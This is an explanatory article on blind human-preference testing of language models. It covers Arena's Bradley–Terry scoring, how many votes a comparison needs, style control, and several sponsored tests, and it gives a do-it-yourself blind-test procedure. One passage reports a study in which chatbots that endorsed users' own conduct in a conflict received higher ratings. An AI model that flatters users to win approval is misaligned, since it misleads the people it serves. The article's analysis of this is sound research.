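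Blinded comparisons also leave out things that people reasonably care about. Voters cannot take price into account, and they cannot judge speed if the organiser holds back the faster answer until the slower one is ready. Most set-ups leave out memory of past conversations, so a model gets no credit for remembering how a treasurer addressed her neighbours last year. These comparisons also exclude familiarity with a model. Someone who has used one model for a year has learned how to phrase requests for it and which of its claims to check, which makes it more useful to them.

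Blinding made Copilot Arena slower. It showed two completions together, so users had to wait for the slower one, and they accepted either completion less often as the wait grew. Chi and colleagues cut the median delay from 1.61 seconds to 1.07 by sampling faster pairs of models more often, but they acknowledge that the tool still did not fully match commercial ones.

### Four designs

Organisers have combined these steps in very different ways.

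| | SEAL Showdown | Copilot Arena | GDPval | MAI-Thinking-1 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Registered users of Scale AI's chat application | Programmers who installed a free editor extension | Professionals from the occupation concerned | Screened raters managed by Surge |
| Whose tasks | The user's own | The programmer's own | Tasks that professionals based on their own work | Expert-written prompts and filtered Copilot logs |
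| When the vote comes | Mid-conversation | While writing code | In a separate review of finished work | In a separate rating session |
| Question | Left, right, both good or both bad | None: accepting a completion is the vote | Rank the work products and give reasons | Rate five aspects of each response, then state an overall preference |
| Who paid | Scale AI | US National Science Foundation and several companies | OpenAI | Microsoft |

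Judges in Showdown and Copilot Arena have a stake in the choice because they use the answer they pick, so they don't have to imagine what a user might want. After a Showdown vote, the conversation continues from the winning answer, and in Copilot Arena the accepted code goes into the programmer's file. But these judges are busy with their own tasks. The median Copilot Arena vote came seven seconds after the completions appeared, which is enough time to see whether a few lines look right but not to test them.

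Putting the test inside the editor changed the result. Chi and colleagues compared their ranking of ten models with other rankings, using a correlation that runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The correlation was 0.62 with Arena's coding ranking and between −0.15 and 0.10 with three coding benchmarks. These figures are rough because there were so few models, but the programmers' tasks did differ from those in the benchmarks, with longer files and fewer competition-style puzzles.

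Of Showdown's voters, 89% had been to college and more than half held advanced or professional qualifications, although Scale describes them as a broad, casual audience and very active users cast only a small share of the votes. Scale classified their education from their résumés, which an ordinary chat service would not have, so the voters may differ from the public in other ways too.

Each comparison in GDPval took over an hour, far longer than a seven-second vote. Its tasks cover 44 occupations, and the 220 that experts graded would take a professional almost seven hours on average. Graders usually compared a model's work with a human professional's, so the models are ranked by how often they beat or matched a person. Two graders still agreed only 71% of the time. OpenAI asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost. They thought it was better than the human version in about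 23% of cases, judged about 29% of it bad or worse, and most often called it acceptable but weaker. A ranking based on wins alone therefore counts a slightly plainer report the same as a dangerous mistake.

In GDPval, OpenAI deliberately tested the models under unequal settings. It ran Claude through Anthropic's application so that Claude could use a new feature for creating files, and gave its own models web search and a tool for running code. This is fair if the aim is to see each model at its best, but the result compares products as well as models.

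In the MAI-Thinking-1 test, which used screened raters and a detailed form, Microsoft's model won 49% of comparisons against Claude Sonnet 4.6, tied 6% and lost 45%. Its win rate was 52% with each tie counted as half a win. The average preference was 0.07, plus or minus 0.06, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. Raters found Microsoft's model more concise and better in style and tone, and about equal on factuality, completeness and following instructions. Against the larger Claude Opus 4.6, it won 43% and lost 52%.

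Microsoft AI's launch post, *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), gives less detail. It says that "users preferred" the model to Sonnet 4.6, but omits the margin and the model's loss to Opus in the same evaluation. The judges were paid raters, and for most of the tasks nobody needed the answer. Microsoft's Azure labs site says that users in blind evaluations rated MAI-Thinking-1 and Sonnet 4.6 "at parity". Both descriptions are defensible for a lead of 49 to 45, so it is worth asking for the numbers.

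Each sponsor had an interest in the outcome. Microsoft was testing its own product. Surge sells this kind of evaluation, now cites the result in its marketing, and writes that leading labs use its evaluations "to prove it" when they want to show how their models compare. OpenAI paid for GDPval and saw Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 come first, which counts in the test's favour. Scale AI supplies data to outside parties and promises to hold back data resembling Showdown's for 60 days to prevent training on the latest votes. Copilot Arena's academic team, which included founders of Arena, received money from Google and Meta, among others, and both companies had models in the ranking. Blinding the judges doesn't control for decisions the sponsor makes before or after the vote, such as which rival to test or which result to announce.

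### A blind test of GPT-5 and GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, a model many people were attached to. Users complained that the new model was cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within about a day. An anonymous developer then built a website where anyone could compare the two models blind. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, picked the better of two answers in each, and learned at the end which model they had favoured.

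The developer gave both models the same prompts and used a version of GPT-5 that does not reason before replying. Both models also had the same system message, which told them to write briefly and without formatting, because otherwise it would be "too easy to see which one is which".

A slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5, but this is weak evidence about users in general. The participants had heard about the site on social media during an argument, and they chose whether to publish their scores. Someone who had demanded GPT-4o back and then picked GPT-5 in most rounds might have posted the result as a joke or kept quiet about it. VentureBeat reports 213,000 views of the tool, but we can't tell from this how many people finished a test.

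The test also didn't address most of the reasons people wanted GPT-4o back. People missed its warm, expansive manner, which an instruction to be brief and plain suppresses. Some had long relationships with the model as a companion or creative partner, which a few isolated answers cannot reproduce. Others objected to losing a choice, or had used different models for different jobs. A person could prefer GPT-5's short answers in every round and still have a sound reason to want GPT-4o back. The site could effectively challenge anyone who believed that a single GPT-4o answer was always obviously better.

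### A test for one person or a small team

The same steps work on a small scale, with a spreadsheet and some help from a colleague. Two models are enough for one test.

1. Write down the decision the test should inform and the question the judges will answer. "Which of these would I rather send after editing?" is better than "Which is better?", because it points to the finished job.

2. Take about 30 real tasks from recent work before trying either model on them. Keep dull tasks in proportion to how often they come up. Remove confidential details, and replace them with invented ones if the task makes no sense without them.

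3. Decide whether the test is of models or of products. To compare models, use the same system prompt, tools and, as far as possible, reasoning effort. To choose a subscription, leave each product as it would be in daily use and accept that the result covers the whole package.

4. Start a new conversation for every task, with memory switched off, and give both models the same text and files. Keep the first answer each time. Rerunning one model until it does well gives it an advantage that the other did not have. If a model fails to answer, count that as a loss, because leaving the task out would hide the failure.

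5. Have a colleague, or a short script, paste the answers into identical documents and remove the names. A coin toss for each task decides which answer becomes A. The key to the labels goes in a file that the judges do not open. If several people judge, each gets a separate random order, and nobody discusses the answers until all the votes are in.

6. Check anything that has a right answer first: add up the table, run the code, open the links. Then vote for A, B or a tie, and mark each answer as ready to use, usable after editing, or useless. These marks show whether a losing answer would have done the job anyway. For a few tasks, finish the work from both answers and time the editing.

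7. After each vote, guess which model wrote which answer. By chance, a judge would get 20 or more out of 30 right only about 5% of the time. A score that high is a warning that the blinding failed. It is not proof, because a judge who credits every good answer to a favourite will also guess well if the favourite really is better.

8. Open the key and count wins, losses and ties separately, for the whole set and for each kind of task. Thirty comparisons can reveal only a large difference, so a result such as 14 to 11 with 5 ties should count as no clear winner.

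9. Bring back what the blinding took away. Use each model for a week of ordinary work, with its name, price, speed and memory all in view. If the blind test was close, these are the right grounds for choosing.

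## How votes become a ranking, and how many votes it takes

A test of two models produces a count of wins, losses and ties, but a public ranking has to combine results from many pairs of models. The text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November uses 9.24 million votes on 427 models, which could form 90,951 pairs. Voters have probably never compared many of those pairs, because Arena retires old models as new ones arrive. To rank all 427, Arena needs a rule that uses two models' results against other models to predict how they would compare with each other.

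### One strength per model

The Bradley–Terry model provides such a rule. It assumes that each language model has a single strength, a positive number, and that a model's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

A model of strength 3 therefore beats a model of strength 1 three times out of four. If A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, the odds that A beats B are *a* to *b*, so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B by 2 to 1, and B beats C by 3 to 1, then A must beat C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. This lets Arena compare models that have never been paired in a vote. Assuming that odds multiply is a strong assumption, because real votes between A and C could easily come out at 3 to 1.

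Arena publishes logarithms of the strengths, multiplied by 400 and shifted by a constant. The ratio of two strengths then becomes a gap *d* between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 100 points to every score would not change any prediction, and a score of 1527 is meaningful only when compared with another score. The 400 and the constant put the scores in the range familiar from chess ratings, a step Arena calls "purely cosmetic".

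### From votes to scores

Nobody can observe a model's strength directly, so Arena looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. For any set of scores, the formula gives a probability for each vote. The product of all these probabilities is the likelihood, and the computer maximises its logarithm:

log L = sum over all votes of log P(winner beats loser).

With two models, if A wins 60 votes out of 100, the best value of P is 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of 70 points. With three models, the fit may have to compromise. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60 votes to 40. From the first two results, the chain rule predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, but A won only 60% of the votes against C. The best fit places neighbouring models 47 points apart, which predicts 57% for each neighbouring pair and 63% for A against C. The order is right, but each prediction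 is off by about three percentage points.

Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, so a model with 45 wins, 35 losses and 20 ties is 35 points ahead of its opponent. Excluding the ties would raise that lead to 44 points. Likewise, in a copy of Arena's text list from shortly before 22 November, the first and tenth scores are 29 points apart, compared with 36 points on Arena's version without ties. On the main list, P is therefore the share of wins with each tie counted as half a win, and the share of decisive votes that a model wins is somewhat further from 50% than P.

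Arena doesn't compare every pair of models equally often, so it gives more weight to votes on the rarer pairs. A model's score depends partly on which opponents it faced, because the assumption that each model has a single strength holds only roughly. If it held exactly, any mix of opponents would eventually lead to the same scores. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the weighting keeps scores unbiased however the site chooses its pairs, but it can't correct for who votes or what they ask. A drawback is that the margins around the scores grew when Arena improved the weighting in July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

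### Why Arena gave up Elo

For its first seven months Arena used Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Many people still call the scores Elo, including IT之家 in its weekly summaries. Elo predicts results with the same formula, but it updates the two scores after every game instead of fitting all the games together:

new score = old score + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, and K sets how far one game can move a score. Suppose models A and B both start at 1500, K is 32, and each beats the other once. If A wins first, it rises to 1516 and B falls to 1484. B's win then moves each score by 17.5 points, more than the first game did, because B had the lower score. A ends at 1498.5 and B at 1501.5. Both models have one win and one loss, but B finishes ahead because it won the later game.

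Giving recent games more weight is useful in chess, because players improve and recent games are better evidence of how they play now. But a fixed version of a language model doesn't improve between votes. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) describes a demonstration in which replaying Arena's votes in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially. Making each update smaller, by lowering K, makes scores steadier, but then a strong new model takes a long time to climb. Arena first dealt with the effect of vote order by shuffling the votes 1,000 times and combining the results. The scores were stable, but the margins of error were too wide because they included the variation from the shuffling.

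In December 2023, after collecting about 130,000 votes, Arena switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which ignores the order of the votes. The average scores and the ranking hardly changed, but the margins became more accurate.

Bradley–Terry gives old and new votes equal weight, so it needs models that stay the same. Arena had been combining votes for two versions of GPT-4 before it separated them. The March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that predicts a 57% win share for the older one. Arena considered whether the gap might have arisen because its voters had changed or because the older version had never faced the newest opponents. It put the March version back on the site and collected 1,000 new votes. The model still did well, which makes those explanations less likely.

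### Margins and rank spreads

Each score on the list has a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true score about 95% of the time. Arena used to estimate these intervals by bootstrapping: drawing new sets of votes at random from the real ones, refitting the scores each time and measuring how much they vary. In July 2025 it replaced bootstrapping with a formula that gives almost the same intervals with much less computation.

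Chiang and colleagues chose sandwich intervals, which remain valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry assumption is false. In that case, the interval describes the uncertainty in the best-fitting score, but that score may predict the results for some pairs of models poorly.

In November 2025 Arena began publishing a rank spread beside each model's position. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above its lower limit. In the copy from shortly before 22 November, Arena gives the leading model 1526 points, plus or minus 10, and a spread of 1 to 3. The tenth-placed model has 1497 points, plus or minus 5, and could rank from 4th to 21st.

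Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. This is cautious for comparing only two models, because one score is unlikely to be at the bottom of its interval while the other is at the top. The third model on that list had 1511 points, plus or minus 6, so its interval just overlaps the leader's. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(10² + 6²), or about 12 points. The scores differ by 15, so a direct test would separate the two models. But on a list of more than 400 models, some pairs will look different by chance, which is a reason for caution about any pair that a reader picks after seeing the list.

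New models have the widest margins of error. Arena lists a model once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 entered the list third with 1504 points, plus or minus 11, on 2,906 votes. By 22 November it was ninth with 1502. Two other models with few votes in September, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, moved by 6 and 4 points, and all three stayed within their original margins. Luck still tends to raise the score of the top model on a crowded list, and raises it more if a developer can test several versions and release the best.

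Outsiders can check much of the arithmetic. In December 2025 the company, then called LMArena, released Arena-Rank, the program that calculates its rankings. It includes the weighting, the interval formula and an extension that adjusts for style. It runs more than 30 times faster than the older public code, which the company had stopped maintaining. But Arena releases only part of its votes, so outsiders can run the method on published data but cannot fully reproduce the current ranking.

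### From score gaps to numbers of votes

On 22 November, Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1501 points, 26 behind the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon. With that gap, the leader is expected to win 53.7% of votes between the two, counting each tie as half a win. The top ten were closer in the first week of September, when IT之家 reported scores from 1507 to 1492. The leader's expected share against the tenth model was then 52.2%.

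How many votes would it take to detect such a preference in a direct comparison? Suppose that *n* people vote, that nobody declares a tie, and that the true share for the better model is *p*. The observed share varies around *p* with a standard error of about 0.5/√n. The usual 5% test declares a difference when the observed share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To pass that test 80% of the time, the true share must lie a further 0.84 standard errors out. So

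p − 0.5 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n = 1.4/√n,

and therefore

n = 1.96 / (p − 0.5)².

(The 1.96 in the last line is 1.4 squared, and it matches the 1.96 in the test by coincidence.) Halving the distance from 50% quadruples the number of votes needed.

| Score gap | Expected share | Votes needed, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points (first and second, 22 November) | 51.0% | 19,000 |
| 15 points (first and tenth, early September) | 52.2% | 4,200 |
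| 26 points (first and tenth, 22 November) | 53.7% | 1,400 |
| 35 points | 55% | 800 |
| 70 points | 60% | 200 |
| 100 points | 64% | 100 |

Ties change how many comparisons a test needs. Arena's vote counts with and without ties suggest that about 24% of votes involving the leading models are ties. If a model wins 60% of the decisive votes, a tester still needs about 200 decisive votes, and therefore about 260 comparisons. Arena's 53.7% already counts each tie as half a win. With 24% ties, it corresponds to winning about 55% of the decisive votes, so the test needs roughly 1,070 comparisons rather than 1,400.

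Each vote helps place a model, whichever opponent it faced, so a public ranking doesn't need thousands of votes for every pair. As a rough rule, a model with *n* votes against similar opponents has a margin of error of 680/√n points. This gives about 10 points for 4,273 votes and 5 points for 20,779, close to what Arena reports for the two leading models. At the minimum of 1,000 votes, the margin is over 20 points, nearly the gap between first and tenth place.

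Choosing which models to pair, instead of pairing them at random, reduces the number of votes needed, but only slightly for overall scores. Chiang and colleagues tested a rule that picks the pair whose next vote should reduce uncertainty most. Estimating the win rates of individual pairs to a given precision took 6,800 votes with random pairing and 4,400 with the rule. Estimating the overall scores took 17,200 votes with random pairing and 16,400 with the rule.

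### Thirteen wins out of twenty

Someone who follows the steps for a personal blind test might find that model A wins 13 of 20 trials, with no ties. That is a 65% win rate, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 82%, so it is weaker evidence of a preference than it may seem. If the person had no preference, one model or the other would win at least 13 trials about a quarter of the time.

On Arena's scale, the interval runs from A being 47 points worse than B to A being 262 points better. For comparison, Gemini 4 Carbon was 222 points ahead of Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model that anyone can download, on 22 November. So the user can't tell from the 20 trials whether A is slightly worse than B or better by more than the gap between those two models.

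The test was unlikely to give a clear answer. With 20 trials, one model must win at least 15 for the result to be significant at the 5% level. Someone who prefers model A 65% of the time would get a significant result in only about one test in four. They would need 87 trials to have an 80% chance of getting one.

If five of the 20 trials are ties and A wins ten of the other fifteen, A's share of the decisive trials is 67%, with an interval from 42% to 85%. The ties make the estimate less precise, but they are worth recording because they mean that the choice of model made no visible difference on a quarter of the person's tasks.

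Repeating the same task makes a test look more precise than it is. Suppose the user ran only five different tasks, four times each. If a model is good at one of the tasks, it will probably win most of the four runs. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of votes by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of votes in each group and ρ measures how alike the votes in a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *m* = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the 20 trials are worth only 8 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 33% to 88%.

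The same correction applies when one person votes many times in a public test. If 100 people cast eight votes each and ρ is 0.1, their 800 votes carry about as much information about the public as 470 votes from different people. Someone choosing a model for themselves can use their own twenty votes on twenty different tasks without this correction, because they only want to know their own preference.

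### Where the assumptions fail

Votes on Arena are not fully independent either. By January 2024 its users had cast an average of 2.7 votes each, but the interval formulas in Chiang and colleagues' paper assume the votes are independent. At 2.7 votes per person and ρ = 0.1, the margins would be only about 8% too narrow, although a few very active voters could make this worse. Arena limits how often the most common prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes, and since September 2025 it has filtered out people with abnormal voting patterns. In a trial on 25 normal and 25 anomalous users, an early version of this filter caught 13 of the anomalous users and wrongly flagged one normal user.

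The assumption that each model has a single strength fails most clearly for closely related models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts, and votes between models from the same company were 1.12 times as decisive. The proposed reason is that people compare similar models on the few details that differ, while unrelated models differ in many ways that partly cancel out. If the factor applies to the logarithm of the odds, a predicted 55% win rate for one version over another would actually be about 57%. Someone deciding whether to upgrade would then underestimate how consistently people prefer the new version.

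Correcting for family resemblance and ties improved predictions of unseen votes, mostly because it accounted for ties, but barely changed the ranking. For newly released models, the improvement in head-to-head predictions was too small to be sure it was real. The evidence therefore casts much more doubt on some of the predicted win rates than on the ranking.

Bradley–Terry also cannot represent a cycle, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that this can happen when different qualities decide different comparisons. A might beat B because its sums are right, B might beat C because it is friendlier, and C might beat A because it is shorter. If each of these preferences holds in two-thirds of votes, the best fit gives all three models the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

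*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) looked for such patterns in an older set of Arena votes. GPT-4 was the clear winner, beating every other selected model more than half the time, but the remaining results did not fit a single consistent order. Some of these inconsistencies may be due to chance, because spreading votes over many pairs leaves few for each. A cycle among middling models would matter little to someone who only wants the best one.

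The mix of prompts probably matters more. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with a newer version of GPT-4 judging the answers. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming and 53% on film recommendations. On Arena's scale, those are gaps of almost 590 points and about 23 points. Thirty prompts give only a rough estimate, but no single gap could describe both topics. The overall score is an average, so it would change if more people asked for help with films. It also depends on who votes, because voters' preferences can differ.

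Arena's mix of prompts has changed. Since March 2026 the site has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and it began counting those votes in May. The new prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and a model did better when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies. Arena added terms to the Bradley–Terry fit to remove both effects. These votes include no ties, since Arena discards a comparison if the user skips it. Counting the new votes narrows the margins of error, but the scores from before and after May measure slightly different things.

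Arena's separate lists suggest how much the mix can matter. On the list for conversations with several turns, the first and tenth models are 59 points apart, twice the gap on the overall list from about the same time. The leader had only 605 votes there and a margin of 25 points, so part of the extra gap may be luck.

### Removing two votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how many votes an analyst would have to remove to change a ranking. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores exactly. The method can miss a small set of votes that would change the order, but the refit confirms that any set it reports does change it.

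In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Removing three changed which models were in the top five. In both of the votes behind the swap, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. Unexpected results like these have the most influence because a vote affects the scores in proportion to the difference between the actual result and the predicted one. A loss that the formula gave a 10% chance has almost twice the effect of a loss to an equally rated model.

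These results are less serious than they sound, because the two votes were the most damaging pair out of tens of thousands. Removing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect. If a model has 5,000 votes, removing one unlikely loss raises its score by only about 0.15 points. The two versions of GPT-4 must therefore have been almost level, with a gap far smaller than the margin of error on either score. Much the same happens in professional basketball, where removing 17 games from a set of 109,892 NBA games changed which team came first, even though nobody doubts who won each game.

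Huang and colleagues also tested rankings that allow for the margins and found that a few votes could still turn a sole leader into a joint one. This is unsurprising, since any rule with a cut-off has cases close to that cut-off.

MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions with expert judges, was much more stable. Changing its leader took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and expert judges explain this. The comparison can't confirm that explanation, because MT-bench had only six models, and a larger gap between the first two would also make the ranking more stable. Neither AI judges nor human judges produced consistently more stable rankings.

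Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the study, but Arena's rank spreads, announced three months after the study's first release, address the practical problem. A reader who sees that either of two models could be first has no reason to care which is listed on top. Random voting is a more ordinary worry than a few badly placed votes. Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

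### Too small to detect, or too small to matter

A test that finds no significant difference does not show that the models are equally good. Thirteen wins out of 20 is not significant, but the confidence interval reaches 82%, so one model could be much better for that person. To show that two models are nearly level, the tester has to decide in advance what range of win rates is close enough, then collect enough votes for the whole interval to fit inside it. A range of 45% to 55% requires about 1,050 decisive votes, even if the models are exactly equal.

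A very large number of votes creates the opposite problem, because it can make a trivial difference statistically significant. If Gemini 4 Carbon really is 26 rating points better than the tenth-ranked model, Claude Opus 4.7, and 24% of votes are ties, then in 100 comparisons people would prefer Gemini about 42 times, prefer Claude about 34 times, and call the other 24 a tie. Voters would therefore judge Claude's answer at least as good as Gemini's in about 58 of the 100 comparisons.

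Whether that difference matters depends on what the better model costs. Gemini 3.8 Flash was 29 points behind the leader on 22 November, which gives the leader an expected share of 54%. Arena puts the median cost of a task at about one cent for Flash and five cents for Gemini 4 Carbon. A company that sends a million requests a month might reasonably choose Flash, but the housing association's treasurer needs only one letter and has no reason to choose it to save four cents.

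Win shares also give no extra weight to serious mistakes, as GDPval's results showed. Suppose one of two models makes a serious mistake in one letter out of fifty and the other never does. The treasurer might care about this difference most. But in a test of 20 letters she would have a 67% chance of seeing no such mistake, and she would need to check 149 letters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

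## What sways a vote besides usefulness

Someone who votes a few seconds after reading the treasurer's letter has had time to notice its friendly tone and tidy table, but not to check the amounts against her spreadsheet. Votes therefore tend to reward qualities that are easy to see, and collecting more votes doesn't correct this.

Votes still carry information about quality. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied a section of Arena where the models search the web before answering. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons again and, leaving out ties, agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreement is legitimate, since only the person who wrote the prompt knows what they wanted.

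### Six things that sway voters

Length has the largest measured effect of any feature of style. Scale AI reports that in SEAL Showdown, answers 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than their rivals won 20% of comparisons, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Longer answers may also contain more useful information. Search Arena's voters also preferred longer answers, but the effect was less than half as large when they had asked for a simple fact. For two equally strong models, the estimates imply that an answer longer by a typical amount would win about 58% of votes overall and 54% on factual questions. Voters' preference for length is therefore not purely automatic, since it weakens when they need only a short answer.

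Formatting sways votes less than length does. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) estimated both effects from Arena votes. Between equally strong models, a typical difference in length would give the longer answer about 56% of votes, while a typical difference in lists, headings or bold text would each give the more formatted answer less than 51%. The estimated effect of lists was more than three times as large when the analysis ignored length, because long answers tend to contain more lists. Having no formatting at all may hurt a model more. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often answered in plain text on Showdown, and Scale AI found that models that did this tended to rank lower. Adjusting for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth.

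Cheerful answers tend to win more often. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used a language model to sort answers into five tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but the number of emojis made almost no difference. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to people who had asked the model to make fun of them. These win rates aren't adjusted for length, and LMArena's example of a very positive answer takes several paragraphs to answer a one-line question about James Dean's dog. In the regression that adjusts for length and formatting, tone has a much smaller effect.

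Agreement with the user raises ratings too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot endorsed what they had done rated its responses about 9% higher in quality than those whose chatbot did not.

The effect of confident wording is harder to isolate, because confident answers usually differ from hesitant ones in other ways. *Style Over Substance* (2025) offers indirect evidence from answers with known flaws. Judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Fluent false statements are harder to notice than grammatical mistakes because they look just like true ones. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities made AI judges noticeably better at catching errors, but did not significantly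 improve crowd workers' judgments. Telling voters to care about accuracy may therefore achieve little if they cannot check it.

Citations seem to give voters a way to check an answer, but many voters probably don't follow them. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to split the answers in about 800 conversations into individual claims, then compared each claim with the web page cited for it. Voters favoured answers with more citations that supported the claim (a regression coefficient of 0.29) and, almost equally, answers with more citations that were irrelevant to it (0.27). Either effect would turn an even split of votes into about 57 to 43. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Broader answers may contain more citations of both kinds, so the citations themselves may not explain the whole preference. Voters did respond to the choice of source, though. They tended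 to mark down answers that cited Wikipedia, perhaps because its articles are long and broad and often unsuited to questions about current events.

### How style control works

Style control is a statistical adjustment that estimates how models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. LMSYS added it to Arena's Bradley–Terry regression in August 2024.

1. For every vote, count the tokens, headings, bold passages and lists in both answers.

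2. Turn each pair of counts into a relative difference, (A − B) / (A + B). Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then rescales the differences so that the effects of length and formatting can be compared.

3. Add these differences to the regression:

log odds that A beats B = *β*ₐ − *β*ᵦ + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + *γ*₃*z*₃ + *γ*₄*z*₄.

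Each *β* is a model's strength, each *z* is a difference in style, and each *γ* measures how much that difference sways voters. The computer fits *β* and *γ* together.

4. Read off the *β* values. They predict the result of a vote in which every *z* is zero, meaning that the two answers have the same style.

Here is an invented example with two models, A and B, using length alone and skipping the rescaling. In 100 votes, the two answers are equally long, and A wins 45. In the other 300, A's answer is twice as long as B's, and A wins 180. A wins 225 of the 400 votes, or 56%, which puts it 44 points ahead on Arena's scale.

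The equal-length votes give log odds of ln(45/55) = −0.20. When A's answer is twice as long, *z* is (2 − 1) / (2 + 1) = 1/3, and the log odds are ln(180/120) = 0.41. The extra length adds 0.61, so *γ* is 0.61 × 3, or about 1.8. At equal length, A's strength relative to B is −0.20, which puts it 35 points behind. A leads on the ordinary list only because its answers are usually longer.

If A's answers had always been twice as long, no analysis of these votes could have separated the effect of length from A's strength. A public ranking can estimate *γ* from votes on hundreds of other models and apply it to A, but this assumes that length helps every model equally on every kind of request. The Search Arena result for factual questions shows that it doesn't, so a single adjustment will be too large for some requests and too small for others.

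Style control moved several models a long way, as the table shows. Showdown's version also adjusts for how long each answer took to load.

| Model | Ranking | Place before | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | Arena, August 2024 | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | Arena, August 2024 | 6 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Arena, August 2024 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Arena, August 2024 | 16 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Showdown, September 2025 | 1 | 4 |
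| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Showdown, September 2025 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Chat | Showdown, September 2025 | 2 | 1 |

Many users were puzzled that the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The adjustment moved GPT-4o mini down and Claude up, as those users would have expected. That is mildly reassuring, although their impressions didn't measure quality either.

### When style is part of the answer

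Forty service charges are easier to check in a table than in a paragraph. If voters prefer the table for that reason, their preference reflects usefulness, and style control removes some of that usefulness from the model's score. Length poses the same problem. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes an answer both longer and better. The regression can't fully separate the two effects, so it attributes part of the improvement to length.

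Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking tied for second place in Showdown before any adjustment. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, it fell to seventh, while the version without extended thinking fell only to fourth. The thinking version is slow because it does more work before answering. If that work improves the answers, the adjustment penalizes the model for what made them better. But Scale AI found that extended thinking helped mainly on difficult prompts, which were uncommon, so the unadjusted rank may have been too high.

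A randomized experiment could show how much of style's effect on votes reflects real quality, which a regression on ordinary votes can't. Voters would see an answer with or without its headings, or a longer or shorter version with the same facts, chosen at random. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such experiments.

Until such trials exist, the choice of list depends on how a person works. Someone who reads answers as they arrive has good reason to look at the unadjusted scores. The adjusted scores deserve more weight if the person pastes the text into a company template or always tells the model to be brief, since either habit removes most of the original style. A model that ranks much higher on one list than on the other is worth trying with an instruction about length and format before paying for it.

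### Checking the claims themselves

A long, well-formatted answer is a problem mainly when it hides mistakes, and style control can't detect those mistakes. On 14 July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking for its text and search leaderboards that combines votes with a direct check of the facts.

Arena takes a random sample of comparisons and splits each answer into single claims. It keeps only objective claims that a web search could settle, such as the age of the US president, and drops claims such as whether the president is doing a good job. AI search agents look up each remaining claim and estimate the probability that it is true, and Arena corrects these estimates using claims it has already verified. The answer with the higher average probability is scored as more factually accurate, and a wider gap counts as a larger advantage.

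If only one of the two answers makes checkable claims, the contest is a tie when those claims hold up overall and a loss for that answer when they don't. If neither answer makes any, only the human vote counts.

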